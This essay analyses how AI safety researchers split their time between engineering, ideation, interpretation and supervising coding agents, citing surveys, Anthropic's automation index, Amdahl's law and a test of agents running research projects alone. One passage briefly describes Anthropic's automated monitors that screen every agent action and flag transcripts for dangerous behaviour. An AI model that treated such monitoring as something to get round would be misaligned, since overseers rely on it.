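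Distinguishing research from implementation may be more useful. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that these are distinct jobs at the leading AI companies. Researchers test new safety ideas, while implementation staff build the successful ones into products without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies often fill the implementation jobs from their existing staff. These jobs require senior software engineers, and engineering experience in them leads to more engineering work.

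The balance between engineering and research may be changing. Shah's team expects to put a growing share of its effort into implementing its research. Rob Wiblin, summarizing his podcast interview with Shah, writes that demand for software engineering is rising relative to demand for machine-learning research, though research taste still matters.

### What employers look for

MATS had done a similar survey in early 2024, based on 31 interviews. yams, Jones and colleagues sorted the skills employers described into three types. Connectors develop new ideas that link theory to experiments, Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. They gave Ethan Perez as the main example of an Iterator and listed Turner and Evan Hubinger among the Connectors.

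| Type of employer | Skills most in demand, in order |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators, Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators, Connectors |

The large companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to work through it. They also required very strong software skills in almost every role, because people who can't work in a huge codebase are of little use there. Most small organisations had grown around one Connector's vision, so they had little need for a second. Organisations began to need managers as they approached 20 staff. A researcher who joins early may therefore spend less time on code and more on management as the organisation grows, even if she would rather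 keep running experiments.

By late 2025 employers still preferred Iterators, but MATS Research described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Research taste means picking promising directions, keeping projects to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more routine execution.

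These surveys show which skills employers find scarce, not how their staff spend their time. An employer may search hard for someone with good research taste and then need that skill for only a few hours a month. MATS also has an interest in the results, since it trains researchers and asks for donations in the 2025 report. It describes that report as a synthesis of impressions from interviews and has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

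The shortage of supervisors may keep some experienced people in engineering for longer than they would choose. MATS Research found that a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality suffers, so organisations often hire people who can work with little supervision. A senior researcher in such an organisation may have nobody to hand her code to.

### Whose weeks get described

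Most safety researchers whose working habits are public are well known, and many supervise others. Junior researchers do much of the implementation but write fewer accounts of how they work. The available descriptions may therefore give too little weight to engineering, even if each is accurate. Nonlinear warned that its ten interviewees were not a random sample.

In the 2025 hiring post, Shah wrote that about ten members of his team had supervised around 50 outside researchers over the previous year, producing about 25 papers. That is about five researchers per supervisor. Suppose a project has one supervisor who works the manager's week from the invented example and five juniors who work the early-career week. Engineering takes up 9 of the supervisor's 45 hours (20%) but 129 of the group's 270 hours (48%), so someone who interviewed only the supervisor would underestimate the group's share.

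A survey of Google DeepMind's staff would also miss the outside researchers, who presumably did much of the work on those papers. A survey that started from published papers and asked every author how many hours they spent on each activity would include them, but it would still miss projects that never led to a paper, which may have involved the most debugging.

The same bias affects ideation. Shah let team members choose their own projects if they could persuade him that the work would be useful and find enough collaborators. He guessed that his own views determined about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number "completely made up". If he is roughly right, much of the choosing happens in conversations between him and the people who propose projects. An account of Shah's week alone would leave out the hours the others spent preparing their case.

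## Time spent directing and checking coding agents

Even junior researchers take on some of a manager's work when they use coding agents. They explain what they want, answer questions and check the agents' work. Supervision time is the hours a researcher spends on these tasks. It doesn't include time when an agent is running and the researcher is doing something else.

A diary or survey designed for people who code by hand has no category for time spent supervising agents, so respondents have to decide whether to count it as engineering, interpretation or neither. In the probe project, for example, they might disagree about how to classify this time if the researcher had asked an agent to write and run the experiment.

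A researcher reads a coding agent's code and notices that it saves the activations one token too early. This is most like engineering, because she is debugging the code as she would if she had written it herself.

The agent corrects the script, runs it and reports that the probe does well on the city statements but badly on their negations. The researcher has to check that the agent kept the test statements out of the training data, which is engineering. She also has to work out why the probe fails on negations, which is interpretation she would have had to do anyway. She may do both while reading the same paragraph of the agent's report.

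A researcher can do both engineering and ideation in a single message to a coding agent. For example, she might tell the agent to save its results after every layer, so that a crash doesn't lose the whole run, and to retrain the probe on statements and their negations together. The first request is engineering, and the second is ideation because it determines the next experiment. The message might take two minutes to type, perhaps after an hour of thought.

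Supervision is therefore a way of working, while engineering, ideation and interpretation are purposes of the work. A good diary would record both, as in this invented 45-hour week:

| | By hand | Through an agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 4 hours | 11 hours | 15 hours |
| Ideation | 4 hours | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| Interpretation | 6 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Papers, meetings, writing up | 13 hours | 0 hours | 13 hours |
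| Total | 27 hours | 18 hours | 45 hours |

Engineering takes 15 hours, or 33% of the week. It would fall to the four hours done by hand, or 9%, if the diary listed supervision separately, and rise to 22 hours, or 49%, if all supervision counted as engineering. Engineering took 53% of the invented week without agents, so it could appear to have fallen sharply or hardly changed, depending on how the 18 hours of supervision are classified.

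### What Anthropic's staff reported in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. Sixty-eight of the survey respondents answered a post on internal message channels, and the other 64 were among 207 people the company contacted directly in 20 research and product teams. The answers weren't anonymous. Anthropic warns that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond, and that staff may have exaggerated its benefits.

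Participants rated how Claude had changed the time they spent and the amount they produced on each kind of task they used it for. On average, they reported spending slightly less time on almost every kind of task and producing more in all of them, and the rise in output was larger than the fall in time. They reported the smallest gains in design and planning, which people tended to do themselves.

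The questions covered whole categories of work, such as debugging. Someone who used to fix 20 bugs in ten hours a week and now fixes 36 in nine spends half as long on each bug but still spends nine hours a week debugging. People can therefore work faster without much change in how they divide their time. Participants also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as data dashboards, extra documentation and exploratory work, wouldn't have happened without it.

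Answers about time clustered at opposite ends of the scale, which the averages don't show. Some people spent much longer on tasks with Claude than without it. Many of them spent the extra time on supervision, cleaning up Claude's code and making sense of code they hadn't written. Others took longer because they tested more thoroughly or persisted with tasks they would once have abandoned.

Anthropic couldn't tell from its survey how much of the time people saved on coding went into reviewing Claude's output, and how much went into more engineering, other work or activities outside work. The closest thing to an estimate came from one interviewee, who said their work had shifted by at least 70% towards reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. It isn't clear whether that is a share of the whole week or only of the time spent on code.

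More than half of the participants said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some may have taken this to mean no checking at all, and others to mean light checking. When interviewers asked how they chose what to delegate, many gave reasons that amount to a comparison of times. Delegating a task saves labour if

i + c + p·r < h

where i is the time to write the instructions, c the time to check the result, p the chance that it needs repair, r the time a repair takes, and h the time to do the task by hand. Everything on the left is supervision, apart from repairs the researcher makes herself. The numbers below are invented, in minutes, with a one-in-three chance of repair:

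| Task | Instructions | Checking | Expected repair | Total with agent | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Page for displaying transcripts | 15 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 180 |
| Code that decides whether a model lied | 15 | 120 | 20 | 155 | 180 |

One employee skipped Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes, and another praised Claude for work that takes little effort to check. The last row shows the typical problem in empirical research. The code is no longer than the display page, but it needs much more checking because an error could change the conclusion without causing a crash. One participant sent throwaway research code straight to Claude because the code's quality wasn't critical. That is reasonable for a quick look at data, but riskier for a script that produces a published number.

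Between February and August 2025, the longest chain of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude needed less oversight, but the total time people spent checking its work may not have fallen. For example, checking takes 18 minutes if someone spends three minutes on it before each of six messages, but 24 minutes if they spend six minutes before each of four.

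In the transcripts from August 2025, front-end development (building the part of a program that people see) made up 7.5% of the Alignment & Safety team's use of Claude Code, the highest share of any team. This often involved building displays for the team's data. An agent that builds a good transcript viewer could save a safety researcher hours of reading, so delegating engineering may reduce the time she spends on interpretation. The team that does the first stage of Claude's training devoted 54.6% of its use to building new features, much of it to run extra experiments.

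Some Anthropic employees worried about what the company calls the "paradox of supervision". People need coding skills to check an agent's code, but they may lose those skills if they stop writing code themselves. If that happens, they will either take longer to check the code or miss more errors. Some engineers occasionally work without Claude to stay in practice, which adds hours of manual coding that the project doesn't need.

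The best models at the time of the survey were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic has released several generations since, so the survey is best read as describing the first months when staff could hand longer pieces of work to the models.

### Who makes the decisions in a session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much wider group. It analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Software and data workers were the largest group, but the users also included managers, lawyers and designers.

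Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. The model also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

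This division only roughly matches the one between ideation and engineering. Deciding whether to test the probe on negated statements is clearly planning. Choosing the token would probably count as execution, even though it determines what the experiment measures. So a researcher can make most of the planning decisions and still leave an important scientific choice to the agent. The percentages are also shares of decisions, not of time, and a single planning decision can take a week.

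Checking may take longer for people who delegate more. Each prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output when the user seemed to be an expert in the task, compared with about five actions and 600 words for novices. At 250 words a minute, reading all the output from one prompt would take an expert about 13 minutes and a novice about two and a half. Experts probably know what they can skip, but the length of the output doesn't show how much of it they read.

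Over the seven months, the share of sessions that people spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, such as deploying it or running pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for data analysis and writing roughly doubled to about 20%. Because these are shares of sessions, they don't show how much the time people spent debugging changed.

Anthropic assigned each session to the one activity that best described its purpose. If someone asks for a new feature and spends most of the session repairing it, the whole session counts as building. A five-minute session counts as much as a five-hour one, and an activity's share can fall while the time spent on it rises, if the number of other sessions grows faster. Suppose a team has 100 sessions in October, 33 of them for fixing code, and 200 in April, 38 for fixing code. If each fixing session takes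 20 minutes of a person's attention, fixing code falls from 33% to 19% of sessions, but the time spent on it rises from 11 hours to almost 13.

The mix of users may also have changed, since management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest among those outside software. Anthropic also excluded sessions that run without a person involved, which make up a substantial share of activity. If people moved routine repairs into automated runs, that debugging would be missing from the data even though it was still being done.

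Anthropic says Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week using the tool. That would be close to half of a 45-hour week, but users may not be supervising the tool for all of that time.

The study offers some evidence against the paradox of supervision. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached "verified success" 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Knowledge of the subject mattered more. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts in the task reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. A safety researcher who understands her experiment but codes poorly might therefore supervise an agent quite well.

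Verified success means that a model classified the session as successful and identified firm evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit approval. A session that produced an experiment that reads the wrong token could still count as a verified success if the researcher thanked Claude and saved the script.

### Code that agents write and people review

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure was 80% in The Next Web's headline and over 90% in The Decoder's.

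Neither percentage shows how much less code people write by hand. If engineers still write 100 lines and agents add 400, agents have written 80% of the code but saved the engineers no time. The actual savings may be large, but the percentages alone can't establish that. They also leave out unmerged code, which in research may include many short scripts for a single experiment.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more research. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) considered several reasons why the amount of code might overstate its value. AI systems may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. They may also speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before. Such code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Researchers may also produce code because they enjoy working this way, even if it contributes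 nothing to their research.

Long-winded code takes longer to review for the same result. Low-value code may need hardly any review, but the researcher still has to decide which code is low-value.

Both news sites report that human code review has become a bottleneck inside Anthropic. This shows that review slows work down, but not what share of working hours it takes. If reviewing one team's code took two hours a week and the volume rose fivefold, it would take ten, unless reviewers read faster or less carefully. But review can also be a bottleneck when it takes few hours. If the only person who understands a codebase has three hours a week for reviewing, changes may wait for days even though review takes up only 7% of her 45-hour week.

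### The automation scale and Anthropic's index

For the automation ratings in their Epoch AI taxonomy, Denain, Kwon and Ho used a scale from 0 to 5, whose higher levels describe how much supervision remains:

| Level | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | The whole task |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, ideas or polishing | The work, much as before |
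| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The three researchers call their own ratings quite subjective. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied the scale to the company's own work to produce the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, one of three sets of figures that Anthropic wants to make public. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was at the "leads" level for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.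 Claude was at "collaborates" or above for more than 90%, and at the autonomous level for none of the work that Anthropic measured.

By subtraction, at least 64% of the work was at the "collaborates" level, where people still direct the AI system closely and assemble the pieces. Supervision was therefore probably a regular part of most jobs.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved. Separate instances of Claude assigned the levels of AI involvement.

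How the 26% translates into people's hours depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose 100 tasks each took ten hours by hand. Agents now lead 26 of them, with one hour of supervision each, and the other 74 still take six hours each. The 26 tasks make up 26% of the work if weighted equally or by the hours they used to take, but less than 6% (26 of 470 hours) if weighted by the hours people spend now. Successfully delegating a task reduces its share of the working week, so an index weighted by current hours would partly hide the automation it was meant to measure.

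The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. A task counts towards the 26% only once it reaches level 4. If Claude had been just below that level on many similar tasks, a modest improvement could have raised them all to level 4 within a few months.

The ratings may also be unreliable because of who makes them. Anthropic itself notes that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The internal records could mislead a human rater too, since a researcher might write that Claude "did the analysis" without mentioning the two hours she spent correcting it. Comparing Claude's ratings of a sample of tasks with ratings from the people who did them would show how large these errors are.

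The index covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, not just safety. Another published figure suggests that safety researchers also use agents heavily. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research. This is weak evidence about how safety researchers spend their time, because ordinary model training uses so much computing power that safety's share of the total would be small however they worked.

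In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each needed one minute of human attention an hour, that would take 500 people working continuously. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a person, and reviewing them would take 25 hours at half an hour each. These systems screen for dangerous behaviour, so a researcher still has to find out whether an agent's experiment measured the right thing.

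In September 2026, Help Net Security reported OpenAI figures showing that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. A high success rate can therefore depend on a good deal of supervision. If 60 out of 100 successful tasks each need one intervention, people spend 20 hours helping when each intervention takes 20 minutes and 120 hours when each takes two hours.

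METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic's staff work with AI for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their using AI models as research assistants. It also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check these conclusions in detail.

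### An itemised budget from one project

A small project from early 2026 has an actual breakdown of hours. Yuan An (2026), in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, describes a pilot study on exam questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test. One researcher directed several AI systems that extracted 1,071 official maths questions, matched them to textbook passages, wrote new questions and scored both sets on 24 criteria. The work took ten days and about 80 hours:

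| Activity | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the research and defining the problem | 8 | 10% |
| Acquiring and formatting data | 10 | 12.5% |
| Pipeline engineering and operations | 42 | 52.5% |
| Designing the evaluation and statistical analysis | 12 | 15% |
| Human quality control and interpretation | 8 | 10% |

Engineering took 42 hours, more than half of the total, even though AI systems produced the questions and generated code. The researcher built and tested scripts that converted documents, divided them into passages, matched questions to passages and ran the generation in stages. Much of this work must have been supervision, but the budget has no separate row for it, so it doesn't show how the researcher's time was split between instructing agents and editing code directly.

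The hours are approximate and come from one person, who was both researcher and subject. Someone with less experience of these tools might have needed far longer for the pipeline. The topic was educational testing, not safety, but the work had a similar structure to a behavioural evaluation, in which one model produces answers and another scores them.

The researcher spent eight hours on quality control and interpretation, which is very little for the amount of material. Two AI judges each scored three sets of about 1,000 questions, producing about 6,300 evaluations and 150,000 individual scores. Reading every evaluation in eight hours would have left less than five seconds for each. The researcher spot-checked the outputs instead.

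One result shows why someone had to check the reasons for the scores. On the criterion for unsupported claims, where a higher score means fewer of them, one judge gave the exam board's official questions an average of 4.18 out of 5 and the AI-generated ones about 4.9. The judge apparently treated references to graphs in some official questions as unsupported claims, because the graphs had been lost when the software converted the files to text. The other judge gave the same official questions 5.00.

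## What a time share says about the gain from automation

Yuan An's 80-hour project on exam questions included 42 hours of engineering. Even if agents had done all of that instantly and without supervision, the other 38 hours would have remained, so the project could have been at most 2.1 times as fast. The same reasoning gives a limit for any time share. Programmers call this reasoning Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

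Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s. That share now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However much automation speeds up the tasks that take a share p of a researcher's time, the overall speedup S can't exceed 1/(1 − p). One of Owen's interviewees thought an agent could automate 60% of their time, which would limit S to 2.5. If the agent did this work five times as fast, S would be 1.9. If it did the work 20 times as fast, S would still be only 2.3.

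The ceiling also depends on how someone counts the hours. The invented 45-hour week gives three different answers:

| What counts as engineering | Share of the total | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, out of 45 hours | 27% | 1.4 |
| Writing code, debugging and runs, out of 45 hours | 53% | 2.1 |
| Writing code, debugging and runs, out of 32 core research hours | 75% | 4 |

The ceilings of 2.1 and 4 both come from removing the same 24 hours of work. The researcher would finish her core research in a quarter of the time, but she would still have 13 hours of papers, meetings and writing up.

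Small errors in a time share matter more when the share is large. Increasing the share from 30% to 35% raises the maximum gain from 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold, while increasing it from 90% to 95% raises the maximum from tenfold to twentyfold. Rough figures from interviews can therefore show that a gain will be modest, but they can't distinguish a tenfold gain from a twentyfold one.

Supervision lowers the gain. If it takes a share c of the original hours, the formula becomes

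S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + c)

With p = 0.6, s = 5 and c = 0.1, the gain is 1.6 instead of 1.9, and even an infinitely fast agent could only double the pace. The same hours must not count toward both s and c. The savings factors of 1.5 to 13 in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) presumably already include most of the supervision, and they apply only to delegated tasks. If those tasks used to fill 30% of someone's week, a factor of 13 would make the whole week's work 1.4 times as fast.

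### More experiments mean more results to read

Amdahl's law holds only if the rest of the work stays the same. That assumption is reasonable for a single project with a fixed plan, but a researcher who saves 19 hours a week will probably use them to run more experiments.

Suppose the 45-hour week contains four experiments, each with six hours of engineering and two hours of reading and planning. An agent makes the engineering five times as fast, so each experiment now takes 3.2 hours instead of eight. If the 13 hours of papers, meetings and writing up stay the same, the researcher can run ten experiments a week, 2.5 times as many as before. Reading and planning then take 20 hours instead of eight. If the 13 hours instead grow in proportion to the number of experiments, she can run only about seven, or 1.7 times as many as before.

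She could instead keep the time for reading and planning at eight hours, or 48 minutes for each of the ten experiments. She would appear to get just as much done and have time left over, but she would be more likely to mistake a bug for a discovery.

Besides a growing queue for code review, Anthropic describes an explosion of new ideas, tools and simulations, far more than its staff can pursue. AI can speed up the remaining work too, for example by building a better display for transcripts. Amdahl's law can account for this if each activity has its own value of s, but someone would have to measure those values.

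### Cheap code can replace some of the thinking

Researchers may also change how they do an experiment. When code is quick to write, as when runs are short, a researcher can try every option instead of working out in advance which is best. She then uses more code and less thought to reach the same finding, so the gain can exceed Amdahl's ceiling.

In METR's July note on Anthropic's researchers, Thomas Kwa uses an economic model that allows for this. Its simplest version is

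Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If β is 50% and the other work hasn't changed, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Amdahl's ceiling for the same share is 2.

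Kwa argues against the lower figure. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, someone who used to spend half her time coding could at most double her other work by giving up coding time, so she could use at most twice as much code, not eight times as much. This argument depends on the new lines being as useful as the old ones, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa tried correcting for wordier code, using a rough factor of 1.83 from METR's 2025 trial. The gain then fell to between 1.8 and 2.1 in a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

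His calculations also show why a time share measured after automation is hard to interpret. All three rows below fit an eightfold rise in code:

| How easily code replaces other work | Coding speedup per hour | Time spent coding afterwards | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

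σ is the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how readily one input replaces another. The gain could be almost the same whether researchers end up spending very little of their time on code or nearly all of it. A fall in coding hours therefore doesn't measure a team's gain, though it would help show which row is closest to the truth.

The share before automation matters much more. Kwa used 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With the shares from the 45-hour week, the simplest version of his model gives a gain of 1.7 for a 27% share, 3.0 for 53% and 4.8 for 75%. He concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree. The model assumes that people divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, which Kwa considers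 somewhat dubious.

### Compute can hold up the next result

Saving labour hours shortens a project only if people's work was delaying it. Suppose each round of an experiment takes three days of coding and one day of reading results, and an agent makes the coding five times as fast. Labour per round falls from 4 days to 1.6, a factor of 2.5. If the experiment takes three hours to run, elapsed time falls by nearly the same factor, from about 4.1 days to 1.7. If it takes 60 hours to run, elapsed time falls from 6.5 days to 4.1, a factor of only 1.6.

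The researcher could work on a second project while the long run is in progress, if machines are available. On a full cluster, her extra experiments lengthen the queue for everyone.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reports interviews held in March 2024 with five AI researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine an extreme case in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. Labour would rise 900-fold, while compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

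Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of jobs waiting for compute. The table gives their estimates of the pace of AI progress and of how much faster experiments would go without bugs. The last column shows the share of time that bugs must have taken up. By Amdahl's law, this share is 1 − 1/r if removing bugs makes experiments r times as fast.

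| Researcher | Pace of AI progress | Experiments without bugs | Implied time lost to bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% faster | 23% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | 33–50% |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 50–80% |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 50–80% |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% faster | 5% |

None of the five researchers expected anything close to a 900-fold gain. Their answers imply that bugs waste between 5% and 80% of the elapsed time of experiments, a range too wide to settle much. Part of the disagreement may be over the meaning of "bug", which the researchers pointed out could include running an experiment on a misguided question. The interviewers found the five through their own professional networks and thought them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. All five were guessing about an imaginary company, and about work to improve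 models rather than make them safe.

Small and large experiments have different limits, which is a more useful finding for safety research. Coding time usually limits the small ones, so faster coding would let researchers run many more of them. It clearly limited the probe project, which used four minutes of computation. But one interviewee warned that some methods work only at large scale, and the same may be true of safety findings. A researcher who studies ten small models in the time she used to spend on one may still have to wait for compute to find out whether the result holds in a large one.

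Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report on a larger set of interviews, held in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. Possible constraints on automated AI research came up in 16 interviews, including compute in 11 and data in five. One researcher at a leading company thought human time was a key constraint for now but would stop being one once models could judge their own answers.

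Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, because generating ideas is easy. If they are right, researchers will spend most of the hours that remain after automation evaluating ideas. Field and colleagues didn't choose their participants at random, and a single author sorted most of the answers into themes, so the 11 out of 25 who considered compute a limit don't provide an estimate of the share of AI researchers who do.

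### Predictions from 2024 and reports from 2026

One of the more sceptical people Owen interviewed in 2024 called a 20% to 50% improvement in productivity within five years an "extremely optimistic upper bound". With a 20% improvement, the same work would take 17% fewer hours (1 − 1/1.2), and with a 50% improvement it would take 33% fewer. In a 45-hour week, that would be 7.5 to 15 hours.

Reported gains have already passed that bound. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey estimated that AI tools had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group it examined, possibly because they knew its earlier trial had found a gap between how fast participants felt they worked and their measured speed. The sceptic was also thinking of coding assistants, which differ from agents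 that work alone for hours.

Researchers at Anthropic reported much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median estimate was about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quoted an earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6, in which 16 employees estimated gains of 30% to 700%. The mean was 152%, or about 2.5 times the output, and the single 700% answer accounts for 44 of those percentage points.

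Amdahl's law gives a rough check on the fourfold estimate. A researcher working four times as fast would finish a 45-hour week's work in just over 11 hours. Removing all the engineering from the invented week still leaves 21 hours, so reading, planning and meetings would also have to go almost twice as fast. The estimate could be right if these researchers used to spend at least three quarters of their time on work that AI now does almost instantly, if AI also speeds up their thinking and meetings, or if quickly written code has replaced some of the thinking. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant.

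Over the same months, Anthropic reported that AI had not dramatically accelerated its progress. In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, which METR quotes, Anthropic put the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling and said it was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration and was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

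Both claims can be true because the poll was about each person's output and the assessments were about the progress of the whole company, which also depends on compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a way to convert one into the other:

R = L^0.55 × K^0.45

Here L is how many times faster the staff work, K is how many times more compute they have for experiments, and R is how much faster research goes. If L is 4 and K stays at 1, R is about 2.1. Redwood Research, which does AI safety research, also attributes a third of AI progress to ever larger training runs, which faster staff wouldn't affect. The overall pace then rises by a factor of

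(2/3 × 2.1) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

which is below a doubling even if every employee really works four times as fast.

The result depends heavily on the exponents. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, which would put the overall gain between 1.3 and 2.1. With an exponent of 0.7, a true fourfold speedup would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic converts uplift into progress differently. It estimated that doubling its pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than it had observed, but it didn't publish the model behind that estimate. Redwood Research thinks a fivefold speedup would be enough.

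A simpler explanation is that staff aren't four times as fast. Redwood Research guessed in April, with low confidence, that AI helped Anthropic about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast without it would. By Redwood's formula, that would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Polls of this kind can't distinguish between the two explanations, and Redwood wants outsiders to interview staff who understand which kind of gain they're being asked about.

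### Two projects that agents ran alone

All of these calculations treat ideation and interpretation as work that people still have to do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when agents do that work as well. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public. One paper, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that analyses tables no longer resemble data it has seen before.

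For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and GPUs for experiments. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The original authors then graded its papers on a six-point scale, as they would a conference submission. They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but otherwise didn't help with the technical work. Of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

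The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their credit. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

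A researcher who had checked the persona project after five hours might have told the agent to collect better data and keep exploring. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this, so their study doesn't measure how much faster a person would work with an agent. It does provide a clear case, which is enough to show that agents can complete the engineering of a research project and still produce a poor paper.

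Two cases are weak evidence of how often agents fail. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%. If each paper independently had that chance, agents would fail on both 49% of the time. Even agents that succeeded half the time would fail on both a quarter of the time. The way the agents failed is more informative than the count, because a repeat of one project with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all of the same weaknesses.

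The graders knew an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approach to the same question. No human team worked under the same six-day limit, so it's unclear how many good researchers would have passed. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

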